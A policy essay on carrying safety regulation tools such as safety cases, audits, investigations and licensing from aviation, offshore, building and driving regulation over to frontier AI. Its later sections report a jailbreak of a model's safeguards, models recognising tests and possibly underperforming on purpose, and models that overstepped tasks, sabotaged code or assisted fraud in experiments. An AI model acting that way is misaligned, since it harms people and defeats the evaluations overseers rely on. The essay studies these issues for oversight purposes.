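England has also copied how aviation investigates accidents. In 2017 the government set up a healthcare investigation branch whose first chief had run Britain's air accident investigations. In 2023 it became an independent body with legal powers, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). Its investigations do not assign blame, and the law limits who can see what staff tell investigators.

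Airliner crashes are rare enough that investigators can examine each one fully. Hospitals have far more serious incidents than HSSIB could examine, so it selects a few problems that affect many hospitals. Hospitals also have no equivalent of a flight recorder, which makes candid testimony more important.

To reduce overlap between organisations, a 2025 government review of patient safety bodies recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. But a nurse who has made a mistake may be less open with an investigator who works for the regulator, and the investigator might have to criticise the regulator's inspections. The United States separated its transport investigators from the transport department in 1974 to avoid that kind of conflict.

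The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) confirms that the revised proposals keep HSSIB's current legal status. England has therefore kept the independence it copied from aviation, after more than a year of uncertainty.

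### Safety cases for tower blocks

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to review the rules. Her report drew on the safety cases HSE already used for major hazards, and Parliament included safety cases in the Building Safety Act 2022.

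The Act's duties cover residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Whoever is responsible for the building must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and explain this in a safety case report. They must also report serious safety problems and involve residents in decisions about safety.

An offshore operator has design records for its platform and can train everyone on board, whereas the owner of a 1970s tower may have no reliable drawings and cannot train the residents or control what they keep in their flats. The offshore regulator must accept the safety case before the platform operates. Most towers were already occupied when the law took effect, so the new Building Safety Regulator has to assess them while people live there.

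There are also far more of these buildings. England has roughly 12,500, and the regulator planned to assess them all in about five years, or about 2,500 a year. When Britain introduced offshore safety cases, HSE received 216 and had two years to assess them.

The worst delays were in another part of the new system, which requires developers to get the regulator's approval before they start building a tower and again before anyone moves in. The first approval should take 12 weeks for a new building, but in 2025 it often took more than eight months. The regulator had too few fire engineers, structural engineers and building inspectors, and it had to assemble a team for each application, partly from councils and fire services. Many applications also failed to show how the design met the rules. Replacing dangerous cladding requires the same approval process, so the delays left some residents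 in unsafe buildings for longer.

In June 2025 the government announced a faster process, new leaders and more than 100 extra staff. In January 2026 it moved the regulator from HSE to a separate body, a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. The delays are strong evidence that a regulator needs enough experts before its approval becomes compulsory. The regulator assesses safety cases separately, so the delays are not evidence against them. It is too early to tell whether safety cases have prevented deaths.

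### What the United States took from the North Sea

After the Macondo blowout in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the United States develop an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. The government instead issued a narrower rule, on Safety and Environmental Management Systems, that made one of the oil industry's own voluntary standards compulsory.

The rule gives offshore operators much the same duties that the 1992 rule gives chemical plants. A 2013 revision gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required operators to use independent, accredited auditors.

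American operators need permits for their wells, but they don't have to convince a regulator that the remaining risk to the whole facility is low enough. Suppose a company's hazard analysis considers a gas leak and concludes that the existing fire wall is adequate. An auditor under the American rule mainly checks that the company did the analysis and acted on it. A British assessor can also ask why the company rejected a stronger wall, and can reject the safety case if the answer is poor.

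The United States had practical reasons to stop short of a full safety case regime. It had few offshore inspectors for the number of facilities, and most of them were used to checking equipment against detailed rules. Rena Steinzor, an American legal scholar, argued in 2011 that safety cases would weaken oversight because the country's regulators lacked the staff and political support to challenge companies' arguments. American companies also often sue regulators, and a specific requirement is easier to defend in court than a judgement about what is reasonably practicable.

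These objections are more about the regulator than the method. A government could answer them by hiring and training assessors first, but that would take years, and there was pressure to act quickly after Macondo. Requiring safety cases before the regulator had staff who could challenge them would probably have produced the kind of paperwork that failed to protect the Nimrod's crew.

### Automated driving

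Car regulation has traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and lights, and left the driving to a licensed person. When software drives, regulators have to judge how it behaves in more situations than anyone could test. Governments have responded by combining tools from several industries. UN experts prepared global rules for automated driving that take this approach, and the UN's vehicle regulation forum scheduled a vote on them for June 2026.

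| Tool | Where it was already in use | What the UN text asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of safety management | Airlines and chemical plants | Evidence that the manufacturer manages safety from design to retirement |
| Safety case | Offshore platforms and nuclear plants | An argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Approval tests | Cars and aircraft | Trials on tracks and public roads |
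| Monitoring and reporting | Airlines | Data on how the system performs in use, and reports of serious events |

The parts make up for one another's weaknesses. Reports from thousands of vehicles may reveal a rare fault that a few days of road tests cannot. Those reports arrive only after the vehicles are on the road, so the most serious dangers must be identified beforehand in the safety case.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar mixture. The government authorises each type of self-driving vehicle under safety principles that must be designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, so a person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for its driving. The company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information. The Act also creates inspectors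 who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

Automated driving suits this approach because vehicles cover enormous distances. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, an automated fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. At two million miles a week, that would take almost three years. If human drivers have a minor crash every 500,000 miles, the same test for minor crashes would require 1.5 million miles without one, which the fleet would drive in less than a week.

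Minor crashes predict deaths imperfectly, and a software update weakens the evidence gathered before it. But a regulator that can study minor crashes still learns far faster than one that must wait for a reactor meltdown. Most of the new rules are too recent for anyone to know whether they reduce deaths.

### Conditions for a successful transfer

These cases suggest several conditions under which a safety tool is likely to work in a new sector:

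- **The main hazards are known.** Surgeons know that they may operate on the wrong side, so a list can prompt them to check. A list can't prompt anyone to check for a danger nobody has thought of.
- **The regulator can judge the answers.** The Building Safety Regulator started with too few experts, and the United States avoided safety cases partly for that reason.
- **The design stays stable.** Evidence about a tower can remain valid for years, while evidence about driving software may need renewing after each update.
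- **Feedback is frequent.** A car fleet reveals common faults within weeks. A tower block may stand for decades without a serious fire and still be dangerous.
- **Operators share an interest in safety.** American nuclear utilities inspected one another because an accident at any plant threatened them all, and few of them competed for customers.
- **The supporting practices move too.** A surgical checklist needs a team that is willing to stop and listen, and an investigator needs staff who aren't afraid to talk.

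This judgement rests on a handful of cases, most without a comparison group. Not every tool needs every condition. An investigator can be most useful when the hazards are poorly understood, and an emergency plan doesn't need a stable design. A safety case needs nearly all the conditions, because someone must identify the dangers, argue that they are under control, and keep that argument true.

### Does AI meet these conditions?

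The comparison with nuclear technology is the most developed part of this debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, arms races or an international agency, and have little to do with preventing accidents at a power plant. A newer group of works on safety regulation within a country is much more optimistic in tone. Their proposals include a single oversight body with deep technical expertise, risk limits set in advance, and an agreed list of incidents that developers must report.

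Critics reply that the two technologies are too different. Inspectors can find and weigh uranium, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to monitor. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz lists further obstacles to safety regulation: AI models' inner workings are opaque, it may be unclear what counts as safe, and developers hold sensitive information. Some researchers would therefore adapt the nuclear model, for example by letting private auditors check a developer's management and security while a public body tests the most dangerous capabilities.

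Hatz argues that comparing technologies can be useful even when they differ. A comparison can supply concepts, help people avoid repeating failed policies, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history but weaker reasons to copy a licensing system, because copying works only if the new sector resembles the old one in the ways that made licensing work.

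Frontier AI models meet some of the conditions for transfer better than others. Because so many people use them, developers can learn about common failures quickly, as car makers can, but they learn much less about rare disasters. Developers also have less reason than the old utilities to share what they know, because their models change often and they compete directly. They still have some common interest in preventing a serious accident, since one could bring strict rules for the whole industry. Governments can hire experts if they choose to pay for them. Identifying the hazards may be harder, since a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses.

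Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tried a more modest transfer, keeping its own regime and asking whether AI components could fit inside it. It used a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators discuss a real proposal without making a formal decision. An early trial, described in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, covered AI for plant maintenance and for a robot handling material in a sealed box. A larger trial ended in March 2026.

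ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of AI from the later trial. In one, AI examines X-ray images of welds to separate welds with unacceptable defects from the rest. In the other, it helps sort nuclear waste and judge how runny radioactive sludge is. For each use, the participants drafted parts of a mock safety case with three main claims: the requirements for the system are well enough defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

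The weld system has a target that engineers can test. It should find at least 90% of the defects that need action, and the evidence should give 95% confidence in that figure. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of finding 29 defects out of 29 would be

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

so a perfect score on 29 representative defects would be enough. Even that may be difficult, because good welders produce few defects to train and test the system on.

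A human radiographer would look at every image the AI flagged but only a sample of those it cleared. If the sample were 1 in 20, the radiographer would catch only about 1 in 20 of the defects the AI missed. Sampling can show that the system is getting worse, but it offers little protection against a particular bad weld. In the waste-sorting proposal, a separate radiation detector that uses no AI checks the items the AI identifies, which gives more independent protection.

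ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. This is encouraging, but the finding is not a formal regulatory position, and the companies have not yet shown that the finished systems would be safe. Each system does a narrow task, learns from labelled examples and stays fixed after training. In some of the planned roles, other steps in the work would partly limit the harm from a mistake.

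More ambitious uses are harder to justify. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the regulator, explains that AI systems generally lack a full specification of what they should do, and that people can't easily follow how they reach decisions. This makes it hard to work out how they might fail, and testing only partly makes up for it. If a system keeps learning while in use, its owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which is infeasible in most cases, according to the study.

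According to ONR, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But the regulator sees signs that careful design of the surrounding system could make some uses acceptable. For example, a simple device without AI might stop a robot arm whenever it moved outside a safe area, regardless of the AI's commands. Engineers would then have to prove that the device is reliable, which is much easier than proving that the AI is.

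ONR also concluded that an AI system needs a new assessment when it is moved to a new use, even if the task looks similar, because the training data may no longer be relevant. A company that uses AI to read weld images at one plant can do this, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot assess every use in advance because its customers find new ones every day.

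## Which of these tools do AI laws use before a model is released?

In December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union required developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU plans to certify some AI products, but mostly for narrower uses. For frontier models, the EU, California and New York rely on management-based rules, under which developers write their own safety plans. Outside audits are mostly voluntary. Yet in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force a company to withdraw two models already on sale.

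### Certification in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as ranking job applicants. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the training data, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements, and attach the CE mark. For most uses, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. Notified bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices. National authorities can make a provider correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

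These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but without a standard, a company that sells hiring software can't easily tell what error rate an authority will accept.

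Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies an incentive to sell early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

A frontier model is not itself a high-risk system under the Act, but hiring software built on one needs the assessment. The model's developer has separate duties, which depend on a safety framework.

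### Safety frameworks as regulation

A frontier safety framework usually lists dangerous abilities, the level of each at which the developer will act, and the protections the developer will then add. For example, a developer might decide that if a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it would release the model only with filters on its answers and stronger security against theft. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of American state bills with rules elsewhere, found that requiring a framework was one of four recurring measures.

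| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developer's main duties | Give the EU's AI Office a framework, and a report on each model at about the time of release | Publish a framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Who checks | The AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases | The state attorney general, who can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general |
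| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The EU code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign it must show that it complies by other means. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models.

None of these regulators has to approve a framework before a model is released. The EU comes closest to having that power. Its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can find that a developer's measures fall short, and the Commission can then require changes or have the model restricted or withdrawn. The omnibus did not delay these powers, which were due to take full effect on 2 August 2026 according to ComplexDiscovery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the office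 among the omnibus changes.

In California, the attorney general can sue a developer that publishes no plan, makes misleading statements about its risks or breaks its own plan. But state officials can't reject a plan for setting limits that are too lax. A developer can also loosen its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A British offshore operator needs the regulator to accept any major revision of its safety case before it takes effect.

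New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

The maximum fines also differ greatly. California's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million in the EU and still $1 million in California.

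A published plan still has some value because employees and journalists can compare it with what the company does. Tech Policy Press notes that SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at large AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because AI is advancing so fast.

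### Who checks the auditors, and who pays them?

Outside auditors could check whether a developer follows its framework. California's governor signed a law on such auditors, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency judges competent to assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending them or removing their status.

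Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A second law signed the same day creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

Audits can also differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI assurance levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and, soon, level 2 for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet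 feasible.

Suppose a developer claims that nobody could steal its model. In a level 1 audit, the auditor might read the company's description of its security, while in a higher-level audit, the auditor might interview staff, examine access records and try to break in. Stating the level would help readers tell these audits apart.

The main dispute is over who may be an auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require outside audits and set standards for the auditors. A rival draft, which Anthropic circulated in Congress and which leaked in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department but let them certify their own competence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who predicted that evaluators would compete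 to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Both SB 813 and Anthropic's draft let developers pay their auditors, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but auditors could still fear losing the client, as Europe's notified bodies could. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years, a harsh report in the first year puts $8 million in fees from the other four at risk.

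Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. They also want auditors to be accredited and supervised by a body like the one that oversees American financial auditors. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could contribute to a common fund, and a public agency could choose each auditor.

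Few people can audit a frontier model, so strict licensing with a demanding entry test could also create a queue like the one at England's Building Safety Regulator. That is a reason to phase in the standards, but not to rule them out permanently. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set any such standards.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told agencies to design a voluntary framework. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

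Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to be covered. Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The order sets no penalty for refusing and no procedure for blocking a model the government finds dangerous.

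Ten days later, the government blocked two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by other means. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

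On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

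Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. The administration's complaint, however, was about how Anthropic responded to the problem. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

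Anthropic then trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable resumed the next day, 19 days after the order.

### Is this already licensing?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created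 one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion.

A developer can still legally release a model without asking the government. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need legal authority that the order doesn't invoke, and that courts would quickly stop one without it. But a company that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight is unlikely to refuse a request and wait for a court to rule, so Conner is probably right that large American developers need the government's consent in practice.

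But they don't get the protections that normally come with a licence. A company that applies to Britain's offshore regulator knows the standard, has a date for the decision and can appeal. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in August 2026 but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A secret process is also open to abuse. Conner warns that a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in.

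Developers dislike the arrangement too. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a written review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

Congress had enacted no such process by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override state laws on frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed that override.

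To block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

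The court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

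The draft would give developers the clear procedure they lacked in June. But "imminent" is a hard test to meet before release, when nobody has yet used the model to do harm. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. Its head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

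In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with the president. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case for and against prior approval

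Prior approval makes most sense where a later recall can't undo the harm. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran on computers that the company controlled, but no developer can switch off copies that others have downloaded. Prior approval also doesn't depend on a developer choosing to delay a profitable product. Governments already block models that frighten them enough, and a law could make them follow known rules when they do. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process.

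Opponents argue that requiring approval would slow American companies while foreign ones carry on. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory. Delay can also harm safety, because the people who defend computer systems lose access to a tool that finds flaws. The government may also lack the staff to handle approvals. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that it had hired no experts for the job and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based".

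Whether a government test before release is worthwhile depends largely on how many models are dangerous and how much harm they would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 release in 50 would cause $1 billion of harm, and that the test catches 80% of those but also wrongly delays 10% of safe releases, at a cost of $100 million each. Among 500 releases, the test would stop 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and delay 49 safe ones, preventing $8 billion of harm at a cost of $4.9 billion. If only 1 release in 200 were dangerous, it would prevent about $2 billion of harm at a cost of about $5 billion. If each dangerous release caused $10 billion of harm, the test would be worthwhile at either rate.

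Nobody knows these numbers for frontier models. The calculation still suggests requiring approval only for the few models that could cause very large harm, and spending money on better tests, since each false alarm is expensive.

### What would a certificate cover?

An aircraft's type certificate describes a design that the manufacturer can't freely change, but a frontier model has no equally stable design. In the two weeks after the June order, Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards but not its underlying model, which was also available as Mythos with different safeguards. A customer would have learned little about either product from a certificate that covered only the underlying model.

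Take an invented model that an auditor tests in March. The auditor concludes that it can't break into a company's network by itself. Each of these later changes could make that conclusion wrong:

| Change | Why the March result may no longer hold |
| --- | --- |
| In April, the developer lets the model run code | It can now try an attack, see why it failed and try again |
| In May, the developer trains it on more programming tasks | It may have learned to find flaws that it missed in March |
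| In June, the developer loosens a filter that annoyed customers | Some harmful requests may get through as well |
| In July, a customer runs 1,000 copies at once | A rare success becomes likely |

In July, the model itself hasn't changed at all. Suppose that each attempt at a break-in succeeds 1 time in 1,000, independently of the others. An auditor who ran 50 trials in March had a 95% chance of seeing no success. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies succeeds is

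1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or nearly two in three.

The model may also have done harm before March. Developers often use a new model internally, for example to write code, before releasing it. If the model has access to the company's systems, it could damage them or leak secrets during that time. An aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype, but AI developers need no such permission for internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use too.

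Repeating the full audit after every change would be too slow. If a thorough audit takes eight weeks and the developer updates the model every two weeks, the auditor's report will describe a version four updates old. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change and included it in the first assessment, much like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. This only partly solves the problem, because a frontier developer often can't predict what the next round of training will do.

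Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of them fails. The March finding might hold only while the model can't run code, so it would lapse in April. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management, at regular intervals. They would re-examine the model after a major change and use automated checks to detect smaller changes.

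The weak point is deciding which changes are major. The developer knows about a change first and has a reason to call it minor, as Boeing did with MCAS. An auditor could look for unreviewed changes, as inspectors can at a chemical plant, by comparing the developer's list of reviewed changes with the versions running.

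## Can a developer make a convincing safety case for a frontier AI model?

An audit can show that a developer follows its own safety framework, but not that the framework makes a particular model safe enough to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that before a major decision, such as a release, the developer write a safety case arguing explicitly that the model is safe enough. A reviewer inside or outside the company would look for flaws in the case, and the company's board or a regulator would then decide.

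A company's safety framework applies to all its leading models, while a safety case covers one model in one setting. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why the model is safe enough even if it falls below the framework's limits on dangerous abilities. Reviewers would treat the model as unsafe until the developer convinced them otherwise. A regulator could use such cases to enforce a general duty of safety without writing technical rules that would soon be out of date.

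Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. The case aims to show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No test can confirm that directly, because by the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, it would take 30 million years without such an event. The case is therefore based on a claim that can be tested, that the model lacks the abilities it would need to do such harm. The evidence includes test results, experts' advice on which abilities matter, and reports by outside testers. The case also allows a margin for improvements after release, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

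Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Researchers there and elsewhere have since sketched several kinds of argument, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks. But Feakins and colleagues found that none of the work they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

### Arguing that the model can't do it

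Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help someone with no hacking experience black out a city. The attacker would have to get into a power company's office network, move from there to the computers that control the grid, and send commands that cut the power. The attack needs all three steps, so the developer concentrates on the second, which it thinks is the hardest.

The developer builds 40 practice networks and asks experts how well a model would have to do on them to be dangerous. The experts set the limit at 20%. Real power companies have staff watching for intruders, so the experts think a model below the limit would give a novice little chance of breaking in.

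In the developer's test, the model gets through 2 of the 40 networks, or 5%. Outside testers then give it better instructions and software tools, and it gets through 5, or 12.5%. That is below the limit, but with so few networks the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. The developer builds more networks, and the model gets through 50 of 400. The rate is still 12.5%, but the range narrows to about 9–16%, so the claim holds for now.

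It won't hold indefinitely, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. If such improvements double the success rate every year, then after *t* years it will be

12.5% × 2^*t*

which reaches 20% after about eight months. A cautious reviewer would start from 16% instead, and accept the case for just under four months.

The main objection is that tests may underestimate a model's ability. The outside testers found two and a half times as much ability as the developer did, and someone with more time might find even more. A model might also do badly on purpose, and the practice networks may be harder than the real ones.

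A developer can make this argument only while the model fails the tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best tests of its models' research ability have saturated, meaning that the models score too high for the tests to show how much more they could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, similarly concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

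### Arguing from safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that safeguards prevent people from misusing it. The evidence might include what share of harmful requests a filter blocks, how long hired attackers need to get around it, and how quickly staff notice and ban someone who succeeds.

An easy way to bypass the filter would defeat this argument, and so would theft of the model, because the thief could run it without any filters. The test results for the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 are good evidence about the one technique it was trained to block, but little evidence about the techniques people will try next.

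The safeguards also have to be running, because even a filter that does very well in tests offers no protection against requests that never pass through it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

### Arguing that the model can be trusted

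If a model could do serious harm and safeguards might not stop it, the developer has to argue that the model won't try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a long version of this argument. One of its claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a persistent tendency to act against their developer's intentions) that the company has failed to detect. It gives four reasons:

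- earlier Anthropic models did not turn out this way;
- the company has experimented with training processes designed to go wrong;
- the training it actually used was somewhat unlikely to produce the problem;
- the company's tests of the models' behaviour make it unlikely that the problem is present.

None of the four supports more than "unlikely" by itself. Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they are fairly independent, like the layers of protection at a fuel depot. They may not be independent, because if models can recognise tests and behave well during them, both the results for new models and the good record of earlier ones are in doubt.

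A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the tests. Suppose that 1 in 20 models trained in a certain way has dangerous aims, and that a set of tests exposes 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If dangerous models usually recognise the tests, and the tests therefore expose only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 4.5%, and the developer cannot tell from the result which case applies.

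AISI reported in 2026 that in about a fifth of the runs of one experiment, a Claude model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested. That March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the company mainly over this issue, because a model's awareness of tests might weaken the whole assessment of its behaviour. Anthropic's August report lists this awareness among its limitations.

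Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with its safeguards off, the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Results like these refute a general claim that a model can be trusted, though a developer could still defend a narrower claim.

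XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have detected that they were being tested. A developer making a safety case for them would have to establish why they behaved better.

### What safety engineers find missing

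Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases for AI but think the existing sketches depart too far from the original method. They mainly object that the sketches concentrate on the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. AI developers also make important decisions long before release, such as which data to train on and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't follow. Most sketches treat these decisions briefly or not at all.

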